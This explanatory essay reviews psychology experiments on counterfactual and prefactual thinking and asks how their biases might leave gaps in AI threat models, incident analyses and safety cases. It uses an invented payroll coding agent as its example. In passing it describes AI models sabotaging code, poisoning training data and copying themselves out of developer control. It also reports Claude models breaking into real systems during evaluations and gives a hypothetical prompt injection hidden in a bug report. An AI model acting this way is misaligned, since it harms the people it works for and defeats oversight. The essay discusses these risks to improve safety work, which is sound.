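# Systematic biases in which AI failure scenarios people find easy to imagine

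## Imagined alternatives and the safety documents that depend on them

Counterfactual thinking means imagining alternatives to past events, such as thinking that a man killed on the road would be alive if he had left work ten minutes later. Psychologists began studying it experimentally around 1980 and have since found that people tend to imagine changing unusual events, controllable choices, actions and recent steps, and leave the rest unchanged.

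Those patterns matter for AI safety documents because the people who write them have to imagine how a system could fail. If some failures come to mind less readily than others, the documents may have predictable gaps. No published study appears to have looked for these patterns in AI safety documents, so the concern is inferred from experiments on other material.

In the best-known of those experiments, described in *The Simulation Heuristic*, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1981) asked students to read a story about a fatal car crash. Mr. Jones leaves his office at the regular time, but the day is exceptionally clear, so he drives home along the shore to enjoy the view instead of taking his regular route. At a major junction the light turns amber and he brakes hard, as he usually does, although he could easily have gone through. When the light changes he sets off, and a truck driven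 by a teenage boy on drugs charges into the junction at top speed and kills him. The students then had to complete the "If only..." thought that his family kept having in the days afterwards.

About half of the first answers put Mr. Jones back on his regular route (33 of 65 in the table, although the text mentions only 62 students). Another 14 had him drive through the amber light, 13 removed the boy, and only 2 changed the time he left work. A second group read a version in which he took his regular route but left early to do some chores for his wife. In this group, only 8 answers changed the route and 16 changed the time. Many answers thus shifted with the unusual detail from the route to the time, although the amber light (19 answers) and the boy (18) both came up more often than the time.

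No student pointed out that Mr. Jones would have passed through safely if he had reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, even though the two vehicles meeting at the same place at the same instant was the least likely event in the story.

Kahneman and Tversky described the answers with a metaphor from cross-country skiing. A *downhill* change removes something unusual from the story, such as when Mr. Jones takes his regular route instead. An *uphill* change adds something unusual. A *horizontal* change swaps one arbitrary value for another that is equally likely, such as arriving three seconds earlier. Students made downhill changes often, uphill changes rarely and horizontal changes never.

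Readers also changed the boy's actions less often than one might expect, given that most people would call him the cause of the crash. Kahneman and Tversky suspected that readers alter whatever they are attending to, and the instructions had directed their attention to the Jones family. So they wrote another version that said more about the boy, now named Tom, who had grabbed the keys during a quarrel at home and driven off. Of the students who answered on behalf of Tom's relatives, 68% removed Tom from the scene, mostly by imagining that the keys had not been on the table. Only 28% of those who answered for Mr. Jones's relatives mentioned Tom.

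*Counterfactual Thought* (Byrne, 2016), a review of the field, describes how people respond to stories about a crash involving an intoxicated driver. They name the driver when asked what caused the crash, but change the victim's route when asked how it might have gone otherwise. Byrne's explanation is that people judging causes pick out the strong cause, the thing that generally goes along with crashes, while people thinking "if only" look for an enabling condition whose removal would have prevented this one. An "if only" thought is therefore a suggestion about prevention, and it can be a poor guide to what produced the harm.

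A *counterfactual* is an imagined alternative to something that has happened. A *prefactual* is an imagined way that a future event could turn out, such as a driver's thought that the shore road might be icy tomorrow. *Mutability* is how readily people change a part of an event when they imagine it differently. In the first version of the story, the route was highly mutable and the exact second of arrival was not mutable at all. An *upward* counterfactual is better than what happened (he takes his regular route and lives), and a *downward* one is worse (his children were in the car).

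### Judging likelihood by ease of imagining

Kahneman and Tversky told the story to make a larger point about probability. They had argued earlier that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most research on that idea concerned the recall of past cases, but people also imagine cases they have never met. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that they do this by something like running a simulation. A person sets the starting conditions, either as they really are or with some special assumption added, then lets the story run to see where it goes or looks for a path to a fixed end state. Under this *simulation heuristic*, the more easily the story reaches an outcome, the more likely the person judges it to be.

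How easily people can imagine an alternative affects their feelings as well as their forecasts. In one study, students read about Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees, who share a limousine to the airport, get stuck in traffic and arrive 30 minutes after their two flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane learns that his flight left on time, and Mr. Tees that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Both men had expected to miss their flights and both did, yet 96% of the students thought Mr. Tees would be more upset, because it is easier to imagine arriving five minutes earlier than thirty.

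Judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind is a reasonable rule of thumb, because likely things are often easier to imagine. Kahneman and Tversky ended with some guesses about where it would mislead people. They expected people to favour scenarios that depend on dramatic events and to underrate outcomes that build up through slow, small changes. They also expected people to overrate an event with one plausible story behind it and to underrate an event that could happen in many individually unlikely ways.

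Kahneman and Tversky used plans to illustrate the second error. Each step of a plan looks sensible, and each way it could fail looks unlikely. But if a plan can fail in 100 independent ways, each with a probability of 1%, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Imagining any one of these failures doesn't make that number feel right. Kahneman and Tversky offered these ideas as hypotheses and said that research was lacking.

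The heuristic seems especially relevant when people have few cases to remember. Someone judging whether an AI system might undermine its own developer can recall far fewer cases than someone judging the risk of a car crash, and has to imagine most of the cases they consider.

### A coding agent at a payroll company

A payroll software company, for example, might give an AI coding agent access to its code and release system. The agent, a language model that works through tasks on its own, would read and edit the code, run the automated tests and propose changes. Once an engineer had approved a change, the agent would start the release that sends it to customers.

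Although the company is invented, its arrangement is ordinary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's heavy use of its model Claude Opus 4.6 for internal coding, in some settings with no human operator. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, October 2026) covers a report suggesting that four in five organisations had suffered outages because of AI-written code.

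A threat model, an incident analysis and a safety case could each deal with the safety of the payroll agent, and writing each one requires imagining something different.

### Threat models: what could go wrong

A threat model describes the ways a system could cause harm and the steps leading to each harm. In one possible entry for the payroll agent, an attacker hides instructions in a bug report. The agent follows them while fixing the bug, the engineer misses the extra code, and the next release sends salary data to an outside server.

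Published threat models are structured in much the same way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one AI developer's framework, which pairs each catastrophic outcome with a scenario "describing the steps involved for this outcome to be realized". The evaluation still recommends publishing more detail on causal pathways so that outside experts can check them.

The first of the four threat models in Anthropic's February 2026 report is close to the payroll case. It concerns sabotage by AI models that write large amounts of critical code inside a powerful organisation. These models might insert security holes or manipulate decisions. Anthropic gives three possible reasons: the models persistently pursue dangerous goals, they do so only in some situations, or they make mistakes that are more innocent but happen where the stakes are high. The company then works through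 eight pathways to harm, including hidden weaknesses in code that would help later models, poisoned training data, and a model that copies itself out of the company's control, and covers "other pathways" under a ninth heading.

Safety staff at the developers write most of these documents, though outside evaluators also produce their own assessments. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

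The imagining here is prefactual. The writer starts from the system as it is and looks for paths to a harm, which is very nearly the procedure Kahneman and Tversky described. A path nobody thinks of gets no safeguard, unless one built for another purpose happens to block it.

### Incident analyses: what would have prevented it

An incident analysis explains why a harmful or nearly harmful event happened and what should change. Its main goal is to prevent future incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

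Suppose the payroll agent releases a change that pays 4,000 people twice. The engineer who usually checks its work was on holiday that week, and a colleague approved the change late on a Friday. The automated tests had never covered that type of payment. The agent had been allowed to start releases for months, and nobody had revisited that decision. Changing any one of these facts might have stopped the double payment. If the company's staff think as the readers of Mr. Jones's story did, they will mention the holiday first because it was unusual, like his taking the shore road, and the gap in the tests late because it was there every day. This is a prediction from the psychology, and nobody has tested it on such a team.

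Structured methods are meant to widen the search for possible causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts them into three groups. System factors come from how developers built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular setting, such as the tools available to the agent or a malicious web page. Cognitive errors are mistakes the agent itself makes in handling the task, such as misreading a request. To identify which factors contributed, an investigator needs records that public incident databases usually lack, including the agent's activity logs and written reasoning.

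AI companies also analyse their own incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes hacking exercises in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. According to the exercise prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic names several measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely: checking every path to the internet beforehand, monitoring the logs live, and reading past transcripts more thoroughly. It adds that the models might have behaved differently if the prompt had disclosed the internet access. Each of these is an upward counterfactual, and the list of fixes is based on them.

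To recognize a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, someone has to imagine how it could have ended badly. Legal definitions do not always require such imagining. Sidhu and colleagues note that the EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has occurred.

### Safety cases: what could make the argument false

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced the idea in 1965, and other safety-critical industries adopted it later. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024.

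A safety case argues for a top-level claim, for example that the payroll agent will not cause serious financial harm over the next year. Narrower claims support it, and evidence supports those. A *defeater* is a reason why some step might be false or might not support its conclusion. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, in which a fictional robotics company wants a coding agent to write product code for robots that operate alongside people. The company has to consider whether the agent might be scheming against it.

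Real examples come from the developers, with some outside checking. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of Anthropic's deployed models contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned actions. Two colleagues reviewed the report internally, and METR reviewed it externally. Anthropic later gave METR an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 to review (METR, 2026). In practice, threat models and safety cases overlap a good deal. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* describes nine pathways to harm, each followed by a couple of pages arguing that the risk from it was low.

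Feakins and colleagues think AI developers have borrowed too little from the older industries. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, whereas safety cases for AI tend to be written at the end and report that tests found nothing wrong. They warn of "paper safety", where the safety case merely confirms what the organisation had already decided.

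The remedy is to imagine the case failing. Suppose the payroll company claims that its engineers catch harmful changes, and its evidence is a trial in which they caught 48 of 50 planted faults. A critic has to accept that result and imagine that the claim is false anyway. Perhaps the planted faults were easier to spot than real ones. Perhaps the engineers knew about the trial and read more carefully that week, or the agent now proposes three times as many changes as it did then. Imagining these possibilities doesn't require undoing a past event, and it isn't strictly forecasting, because the claim may already be false today. Of the three tasks, this one is the least like what Mr. Jones's readers did, and the experiments on undoing are the least directly relevant to it.

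## Which parts of an event people change when they imagine it otherwise

Readers of the Mr. Jones story could have changed almost anything in it, but 123 of their 127 first answers changed one of the same four things. Later experiments with other stories found similar agreement. According to Byrne's 2016 review, people tend to make exceptional events normal and to change controllable events, actions, and the latest of several independent events. They also tend to add something rather than take something away, and they imagine better outcomes more often than worse ones. Children start to make these choices between the ages of six and eight, and people in different cultures make them too.

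Researchers have studied exceptions most thoroughly, while little evidence supports the preference for additions. In many of the best-known experiments, researchers asked who would feel more regret, which isn't quite the same as asking what people would change.

### Exceptional events

The route was unusual in one version of the crash story, and the time was unusual in the other. Changing the route therefore made the story more normal (a downhill change) for one group of readers and less normal (an uphill change) for the other. Of the 59 answers that changed the route or the time, 49 were downhill changes and 10 were uphill.

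Kahneman and Tversky called the preference for downhill changes, which replace an exception with the norm, perhaps the major rule of mental simulation. They used the skiing metaphor to convey that the mental distance from an exception to the norm is shorter than the distance from the norm to that exception.

How rare uphill changes are depends on whose habits count as normal. In both versions Mr. Jones often brakes hard at lights he could have driven through, and 33 of the 127 answers had him drive through this one. That would be out of character for him but ordinary for many drivers. Kahneman and Tversky didn't say which kind of change this is. If it counts as uphill, about a third of all the answers made uphill changes.

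Later studies mostly asked about feelings. Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, described two men who have similar accidents on the way home, Mr. Adams on his regular route and Mr. White on one he takes only when he wants a change of scenery. Of 92 people, 82% thought Mr. White would be more upset. In another of their stories, two drivers each pick up a hitchhiker who robs them. Of 138 people, 88% expected the driver who almost never gives lifts to feel more regret.

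Kutscher and Feldman (2019), in *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret*, gave both stories to 342 people online and got almost the same figures, 81% and 92%. They preregistered the study, meaning they published their plan before collecting any data.

Kutscher and Feldman could not reproduce a classic result about compensation. In 1986, Miller and McFarland told participants about a man who walks in on a robbery and is shot, losing the use of his right arm, either at his usual shop or at one he rarely visits. Participants awarded him more compensation when it happened at the unusual shop. Kutscher and Feldman tried this twice, with 342 people each time, and found almost no difference in the awards. The same participants did expect the man to feel more regret when he was shot at the unusual shop. Kutscher and Feldman had to reconstruct the story because Miller and McFarland had not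 published it in full, but the regret result suggests that their version still conveyed what was unusual.

The hitchhiker and accident stories probably exaggerate the effect because they present two men together. Mr. Adams and Mr. White differ in only one way, and the question encourages readers to base their answer on that difference. In the robbery study, each person read about only one man, and the effect on regret was much smaller.

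Fillon, Kutscher and Feldman (2020), in *Impact of past behavior normality*, combined 48 studies of the exceptionality effect and kept the two designs apart. They measured its size with a statistic called Hedges' *g*, which is roughly:

*g* = (average score after an exception − average score after a routine) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation describes how much individual scores vary within a group, and *g* includes a slight correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.60 means that people who read about an exception scored, on average, 0.6 standard deviations higher than people who read about a routine. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, a random person from the exception group outscores a random person from the routine group about 66% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

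Across 35 experiments in which people judged one kind of behaviour at a time, Fillon and colleagues found a *g* of 0.60. Across 13 side-by-side comparisons it was 1.98, which corresponds to about 92%. The 35 experiments break down by what the researchers measured:

| Measure | *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Regret and other feelings | 0.66 | 0.40 to 0.92 |
| Punishment for the offender | 0.51 | 0.30 to 0.73 |
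| Self-blame | 0.44 | 0.18 to 0.69 |
| Counterfactual thought | 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.70 |
| Compensation for the victim | 0.39 | 0.11 to 0.66 |

Counterfactual thought is the most relevant measure for safety documents, because their writers have to come up with alternatives rather than judge how much regret someone would feel. Its *g* of 0.39 (about 61%, calculated the same way) rests on only five experiments, and the interval runs from almost no effect to a fairly strong one. It would be a mistake to quote the 0.60 as the size of the bias in what people imagine, but the evidence doesn't establish that the effect on thoughts is weaker, since Fillon and colleagues found no reliable difference when they compared the measures in pairs.

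Another reason for caution is that some of these experiments counted how many alternatives people produced, and others asked how far people agreed with statements about what "should have been". These scores measure how much people think about alternatives, and are only indirect evidence of which part of the event they change.

Kahneman and Tversky's counts are more direct. Readers changed the route in 51% of answers when it was unusual and 13% when it wasn't, which a standard conversion puts at roughly *g* = 1.1. That difference is large, but it comes from a single study with about 60 readers per version, which they described as preliminary.

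Selective publication doesn't seem to explain the pooled result. One statistical check suggested that eight studies with weaker results might be missing, but the 30 published experiments and the 5 unpublished ones had almost identical averages (0.60 and 0.61).

### Controllable events

Girotto and colleagues (1991) wrote the standard story for studying how a character's control over events affects which ones people change. A man arrives home too late to save his dying wife because several events delay him. He could have avoided some of them, such as stopping at a bar for a beer, but not others, such as a traffic jam. When readers imagine a different ending, they mostly change his decision to stop at the bar.

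People don't mentally change every action that was under someone's control. In a variation that Byrne describes, one of the delays is a visit to the man's elderly parents. He could have driven past their house as easily as past the bar, yet readers tend not to wish that he had. They seem to look for something he both could and should have done differently.

The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. People who have lost a spouse or child in a traffic accident that was not the victim's fault tend to dwell more on their own actions, such as letting the victim go out to the shop that evening, than on what the other driver did. But people who take part in an experimental task themselves often imagine changing things they couldn't control.

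There seems to be no preregistered replication of the 1991 study. The closest thing is a comparison within the robbery experiments, where some participants read that the man went to the unusual shop because he wanted a change, and others that his regular shop had closed for renovations. Kutscher and Feldman found that participants expected more regret when he had chosen to go, by 0.24 standard deviations in one experiment (small enough to be chance) and 0.42 in the other. This fits the controllability effect, but the comparison covers only regret. Participants also expected more regret when he had to use the unusual shop than when he went to his regular one, so the effects of exceptions and control are at least partly separate.

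### Actions

In Kahneman and Tversky's story about two investors, Mr. Paul considers moving his money from company A to company B but decides against it. Mr. George moves his from company B to company A. Each learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with shares in company B. Kahneman and Miller report that 92% of 138 people expected Mr. George, who acted, to feel more regret. Their explanation is that people find it easier to imagine not doing something they did than doing something they didn't do.

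Feldman (2019), in *What is normal?*, cites six earlier replications and several studies that found the effect in other cultures. As with exceptions, the effect depends on the study design. It became very weak when N'gbala and Branscombe (1997) had each participant read about only one person.

Feldman's experiments suggest that acting matters mainly because doing nothing is usually the normal course. In one, 231 students in Hong Kong read about two football coaches whose teams both lose 3–0, one after replacing three players before the match and the other after keeping the same team. Some students read that the coaches live in a society that prizes action, and others that it prizes leaving things alone. Some also read that both teams had lost their previous match 4–0, and others that both had won it 4–0.

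The students rated who would feel more regret on a scale from 1 (definitely the coach who changed nothing) to 6 (definitely the coach who made changes). With an active society and a previous defeat, the average was 2.81, closer to the coach who changed nothing. So when everyone expects action, people expect more regret from the person who failed to act.

The pattern can also reverse over time. Byrne describes studies about students whose choice to change college, or to stay, worked out badly. Readers think the student who moved will feel worse at first, but the one who stayed will feel worse in the long run. This reversal seems to depend on not knowing how the other choice would have turned out. With investments, where people can look up how the other shares did, they still imagine changing the action, even in the long run.

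### The latest event or the first

Miller and Gunasegaram (1990) asked people to imagine a game in which two players each toss a coin and both win $1,000 if the coins match. The first player tosses heads, the second tosses tails, and neither wins anything. Most people think "if only the second player had tossed heads". They also expect the second player to feel guiltier, and 92% thought the first player would be more likely to blame the second than the other way round.

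Kahneman and Miller had found something similar in a much simpler task. When they asked people to change one letter in the pair XF as quickly as possible, most changed the F.

The coin-toss result held up in a small preregistered replication, Nordbø's (2023) bachelor's thesis *Revisiting Temporality Effect*. People again changed the later toss, and they expected the second player to feel more guilt and be blamed more. When the players won, people still changed the later toss but didn't expect either player to feel more relief. An exploratory extension removed and even reversed the effect, which Nordbø took as a sign that order matters less when the players make choices.

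The effect also depends on the events being independent. Wells and colleagues (1987) told people about someone who arrives too late for a sale after a series of delays. When each delay causes the next, for example if waiting at a pedestrian crossing leads to getting caught in a traffic jam, people imagine the first one going differently.

So the order of the steps doesn't by itself predict which one people will imagine changing in the payroll agent's double payment. Much depends on how the people involved think the steps are connected. The Friday approval came last, but someone who sees it as a consequence of the decision to let the agent start releases might well imagine changing that decision instead.

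### Additions and improvements

According to Byrne, people more often add something to an event ("If only he had worn a seatbelt") than delete something from it ("If only he had not gone out"). This is the least reliable of the patterns, because Byrne's review gives no figure for the strength of the preference and because it seems to conflict with the action effect. Imagining that Mr. George never switched his shares means deleting something he did.

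The preference for better outcomes has more support. Kahneman and Miller describe an unpublished study by Read (1985), who showed people the hands of two card players and asked them to alter the result by changing one card. A significant majority strengthened the losing hand rather than weakening the winning one. Very strong hands are unusual, so a preference for removing exceptions should have led people to weaken the winning hand instead.

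In another of Kahneman and Miller's examples, two tennis players are knocked out of a tournament in a tie-break, one when the opponent serves an ace and the other by making an unforced error. Of 92 people asked, 85% said the player who made the error would spend more time thinking about the match that night. That player can imagine winning by playing better, while the other has to imagine the opponent playing worse.

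Circumstances can also reverse this preference. Byrne reports that tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami in Southeast Asia thought far more often about how things could have been worse than about how they could have been better, and saw themselves as lucky. People in a good mood also produce more of these "downward" counterfactuals than usual, according to *Mental models and counterfactual thoughts about what might have been* (Byrne, 2002).

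### Why people change these parts

Psychologists disagree about what ties the patterns together. In Kahneman and Miller's norm theory, people judge how normal an event is after it has happened, by comparing it with what it brings to mind, such as memories of similar occasions or alternatives made up on the spot. People take some features of the event for granted, so those features stay fixed in all these comparisons. The features that vary are the mutable ones.

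Kahneman and Miller define the normality of a value as how easily it comes to mind, divided by how easily the most available value comes to mind. For Mr. Jones's journey home, the regular route would score 1 and the shore road less than 1. In these terms, the downhill preference means that a crash on the shore road strongly evokes the regular route, while a crash on the regular route mostly evokes other drives along it.

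Normality scores differ from probabilities in that several competing possibilities can each have a normality close to 1, while their probabilities must add up to 1. Kahneman and Miller give the example of a tennis favourite who loses the first set. People may find that news more surprising than the news that the favourite lost the first set but won the match, even though losing the set and winning the match can't be more probable than losing the set.

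Norm theory also describes what people leave unchanged. In one small experiment, Kahneman and Miller gave participants a list of ten weightlifters with their body weights and best lifts. The last entry broke the trend, and participants who found it surprising could correct it. Of those who changed just one number, 86% changed the lift rather than the body weight. People apparently take causes for granted and adjust the effects. Kahneman and Miller suggested that people likewise take for granted whatever they aren't attending to.

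Byrne has a related explanation based on mental models, the small sets of possibilities that people hold in mind when they think about a situation. To understand some parts of an event, people already have to think of an alternative. Anyone who follows Mr. George's story has to picture him with his old shares and then with his new ones, so they already have in mind the alternative in which he kept the old shares. Mr. Paul has the same shares throughout, so a reader has to construct the alternative.

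If that is right, supplying a different alternative should change what people undo, and in several experiments it did. In one story, a gambler who usually places medium bets places a small one and loses out. When readers learned that a large bet would have done better, they wished he had placed the large bet, even though it was just as unusual for him as the small one. In a version of the coin game, the first player tosses heads, but a technical hitch forces a restart. The first player then tosses tails and the second tosses heads. Readers of this version undid the first player's toss, because they had already seen it come up heads.

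These results also fit norm theory fairly well, since both explanations depend on which alternatives are available. They are harder to reconcile with explanations based on probability. In *Crediting Causality*, Spellman (1997) proposed that people judge each event by how much it changed the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Before the first coin toss, the players have a 50% chance of winning. After it, the chance is still 50%, whichever way the coin lands. The second toss reduces the chance to zero, so all of the change comes from the second player's toss. In a causal chain, the first event can make the rest likely and so account for most of the change. Spellman's rule therefore explains both order patterns with a single calculation, and people's judgments in four experiments followed it.

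But the technical hitch in the coin game doesn't change any of the probabilities, and the effect still disappears. Nordbø also concluded that the replication results favoured an explanation based on available alternatives. However, *When contributions make a difference* reports that the last player in a team challenge gets less blame or credit if the result was already settled before that player's turn, as Spellman's rule implies.

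The two sides may partly be answering different questions. Spellman asked people what caused an outcome, while Byrne asked people how it could have gone otherwise. People often answer those questions differently, as they did about the intoxicated driver.

Petrocelli and colleagues (2011) studied how the probability of an imagined alternative affects judgments of responsibility. They described a game-show contestant who picks the wrong door and misses a chance to win by answering a trivia question. People held the contestant more responsible when he had nearly picked the right door and also knew the trivia topic well, which made the alternative both likely to happen and likely to lead to a win.

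The case of Mr. Jones is evidence against this account. Arriving three seconds earlier was about as likely as arriving when he did, and it would have saved him. If the account were right, this should have been a popular answer, but no reader gave it. Kutscher and Feldman's participants also rated Mr. Adams's and Mr. White's accidents as almost equally coincidental (about 5.7 on a seven-point scale for each), yet most of them expected Mr. White to be more upset.

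Other explanations treat a counterfactual as a small change to a causal model, a map of what causes what. To imagine that an event didn't happen, a person cuts the links leading into it and leaves everything earlier alone. Rips (2010) tested this with a device in which either component A or component B can switch on component C. If people reasoned this way, they would say that A would still have operated if C had not. Instead, they said A wouldn't have operated, presumably because a working A would have switched C on. They had reasoned backwards from C to its causes, which may also be why people go back to the start of a causal chain.

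No single theory explains all of this. For someone trying to widen a list of possible failures, the most useful finding is probably that each of the four main patterns disappears under some conditions, often when people have another alternative to consider. The patterns therefore seem more like habits than fixed limits on what people can imagine.

### When the pattern is a mistake

Byrne (2008), in *Précis of The Rational Imagination*, argues that people imagine alternatives by the same principles they use in rational thought. Both involve thinking through possibilities, and people can hold only a few in mind, so it makes sense to start with the ones that come to mind most easily. Whether the imagined alternatives are any good depends on what a person needs them for.

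Focusing on what someone could have controlled is often useful. A driver can't do much about traffic jams but can decide not to stop at a bar. In an experiment with anagrams, people who thought about how they could have done better worked longer on the next set than those who thought about how they could have done worse, and their performance improved. Blackjack players who expect another round also produce more counterfactuals than those who don't, which suggests that people imagine alternatives partly to prepare.

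The same focus can also lead bereaved people to torment themselves over an errand they could have prevented, even when they know another driver caused the crash.

Some of the other preferences are hard to defend for any purpose. In the coin game, both tosses are random and either could have produced a match, so the second player deserves no more blame than the first. The action effect can cause harm. Byrne links it to people who decide against a vaccine even though it is less risky than the illness, because they give more weight to harm caused by acting than to harm caused by not acting.

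Focusing on what was unusual is sometimes justified. If a process has worked hundreds of times and fails on the one day when something was different, the difference is worth investigating. The payroll company would have good reason to ask about its absent engineer if that engineer had caught similar mistakes before. But if the agent had never handled that type of payment before, the engineer's good record is weak evidence about whether they would have caught the error, and bringing them back would not fix the gap in the tests.

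How useful an imagined change is also depends on who imagines it. The three seconds that readers of Mr. Jones's story overlooked would not help a driver, who cannot plan a journey to avoid one particular truck. A road engineer, however, could keep all the lights at a junction red for a few seconds before one turns green. This would protect some drivers from vehicles that run a red light, whatever route the drivers took and whenever they left work.

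## Whether the patterns carry over to imagining future failures

Most experiments on undoing start with a bad outcome, which people usually undo with a downhill change, by removing something unusual. A threat model starts with a working system, so to reach a failure the writer has to make an uphill change, by adding something unusual, such as an attacker's instructions in a bug report. Kahneman and Tversky's readers rarely made uphill changes.

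The exceptionality effect therefore doesn't translate directly into a prediction about threat models. If everything in the payroll company's process is normal, there is no exceptional event for people to change back to normal. They might find failures hard to imagine in general, or they might start with whichever part of the process they can most easily picture going differently, which may not be the part they would change after an accident.

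The people imagining the events also differ in how involved they are. Readers of Mr. Jones's story had nothing to do with the crash, while the payroll company's engineers built the system and will run it tomorrow. Researchers have tested the effects of looking ahead and of being involved, mostly by checking whether people imagine changing things they can control.

### Looking back and looking ahead

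Ferrante, Girotto and colleagues (2013), in *Improving the past and the future*, ran two experiments in which people failed a task and then completed a sentence. Some completed "Things would have been better if...", and others completed a similar sentence about how the next game would be better. People looking back tended to change things they couldn't control, such as the time limit or their own skill at logic, while people looking ahead mostly mentioned concentrating more or trying another strategy. Controllable features made up 43% of thoughts about the past and 78% of thoughts about the next game. Each group had roughly 30 to 40 people.

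Stragà and Ferrante, in *Will You Train Harder for the Next Marathon?*, found the same asymmetry among athletes who had just run a marathon. Stragà, Faiella and colleagues, in *The game would have been better for me if…*, found it in children aged 8 to 13.

Part of the gap may come from researchers defining "controllable" as whatever a person could change in the next attempt. In one replication, coders classed "If I had slept more" as uncontrollable, although the person could presumably have gone to bed earlier. People looking ahead also know that the rules will stay the same, so imagining a longer time limit isn't realistic.

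People in these experiments imagined doing better, whereas threat modelling involves imagining doing worse. *Examining the Preparatory Function of Counterfactual Thinking* (Bogani, 2023) cites several other replications, one of which comes closer to threat modelling because it included people who had succeeded. Students in Venice did a word-search puzzle, and half of them, chosen at random, were told they had done well. Some of these students then wrote how things could have been worse, and others how things could be worse in the next game. Of their first answers, 20% of those about the past changed something controllable, compared with 60% of those about the next game. Among people online who had actually solved a reasoning puzzle, the figures were 11% and 45%.

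When people who have succeeded at something imagine failing at it next time, about half think first of their own lapses in attention or strategy. If the payroll engineers did the same, they would readily list ways they might review the agent's code carelessly. The experiments don't show whether the engineers would as readily list failures that begin with the agent or an attacker.

### Taking part and looking on

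Girotto, Ferrante and colleagues (2007), in *Postdecisional counterfactual thinking by actors and readers*, compared people who experienced a failure (actors) with people who read about one (readers). The Association for Psychological Science's *Shoulda, Woulda, Coulda…* describes the procedure. Actors chose between two sealed envelopes, one supposedly containing an easy maths problem and the other a difficult one, and could win a reward by solving the problem inside. Both problems were nearly impossible to solve in the time allowed. After failing, actors wrote down at least one way things would have been better for them. Readers did the same for a character who had made the same choice and failed.

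Readers tended to change the character's choice ("If she had picked the other envelope"), while actors tended to change the problem, for example by imagining that they could have used a calculator. The difference also appeared when nobody could have blamed the actors for their choice, which suggests that they weren't just making excuses. Girotto and colleagues concluded that actors and readers have different information. Someone who has just struggled with a long multiplication knows a lot about what made it hard, while a reader mainly knows that there were two envelopes.

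People who watch someone fail seem to think more like actors than like readers. *Counterfactual thoughts by experienced, observed and narrated events* (2011), by Girotto and several of the same colleagues, reports four studies in which someone chose the harder of two tasks and failed. Readers imagined the person choosing the easier task, while observers, like actors, imagined other ways of solving the chosen task. Observers had no failure of their own to excuse, which is further evidence against the self-protection explanation. The proposed explanation is that experiencing or watching an event engages people's attention more than reading about it does.

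Being involved may affect the other patterns too. Faiella, whose doctoral thesis reviews the 2007 studies, reports that actors, who had just experienced a failure, changed normal events into exceptional ones (an uphill change), added elements that had not been part of the situation, and produced more counterfactuals about inaction than readers did. There is also some doubt about the exceptionality effect in readers. Bogani cites Trabasso and Bartolone's (2003) argument that the crash story explained why Mr. Jones did something unusual (to enjoy the view or do chores), and that this explanation may have made that detail easier to change.

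The best evidence on imagining how a success could have gone wrong comes from *“If Only” Counterfactual Thoughts about Cooperative and Uncooperative Decisions in Social Dilemmas* (Pighin, Byrne and Tentori, 2021). Students played one of three games for chocolates or read about someone who did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. They get three chocolates each if both cooperate and one each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets five and the other player gets none. The students who played were told that their opponent was another participant, but it was a computer program that produced the outcome needed for the experiment.

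When the game ended badly, 71% of the Prisoner's Dilemma players wished the other player had chosen differently, while 92% of readers changed the main character's choice. The other two games produced the same split, though fewer readers changed the character's choice (68% and 66%). Another 33 readers received as many chocolates as the character won, and most of them still changed the character's choice.

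When people were asked how a game that ended well could have gone worse, most of the difference between players and readers disappeared. Between 66% and 85% of players changed only something outside the player's control, nearly always the other player's choice. So did 49%, 60% and 72% of readers in the three games. In the first game, another 31% of readers changed both players' choices, and 20% changed only the main character's. The controllability effect, which had looked strong when readers imagined how a bad outcome could have been better, didn't appear.

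The two closest comparisons to threat modelling therefore give different results. When people look back at a success, their own or someone else's, they mostly imagine it failing because of something outside the main person's control, but when they look ahead to their own next attempt, they are much more likely to think of what they themselves might do wrong. A premortem mixes looking back and looking ahead, because a team assumes that its plan has already failed. None of these experiments asked outsiders how somebody else's working system might fail in future, which is what an external evaluator of the payroll agent would have to do.

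### The dispute over preparation

The asymmetry has become part of a larger argument about why people think counterfactually. Roese and Epstude's functional theory holds that they do so mainly to prepare for the future. A failure prompts people to look for something they could have done differently. That thought can then help them by producing a specific intention ("next time I'll leave earlier") or by making them more motivated in general, whatever the thought was about.

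The theory fits the finding that readers mostly change what the character could control. People's memories of their own lives also give it some support. Bogani describes interviews with parents who had lost a baby to sudden infant death syndrome. Most of those who still had "if only" thoughts after 18 months focused on their own behaviour. However, the condition has no known cause, so it is hard to see what those thoughts could have prepared them for. Counterfactual thinking has improved performance in some experiments, including the anagram experiment Byrne describes.

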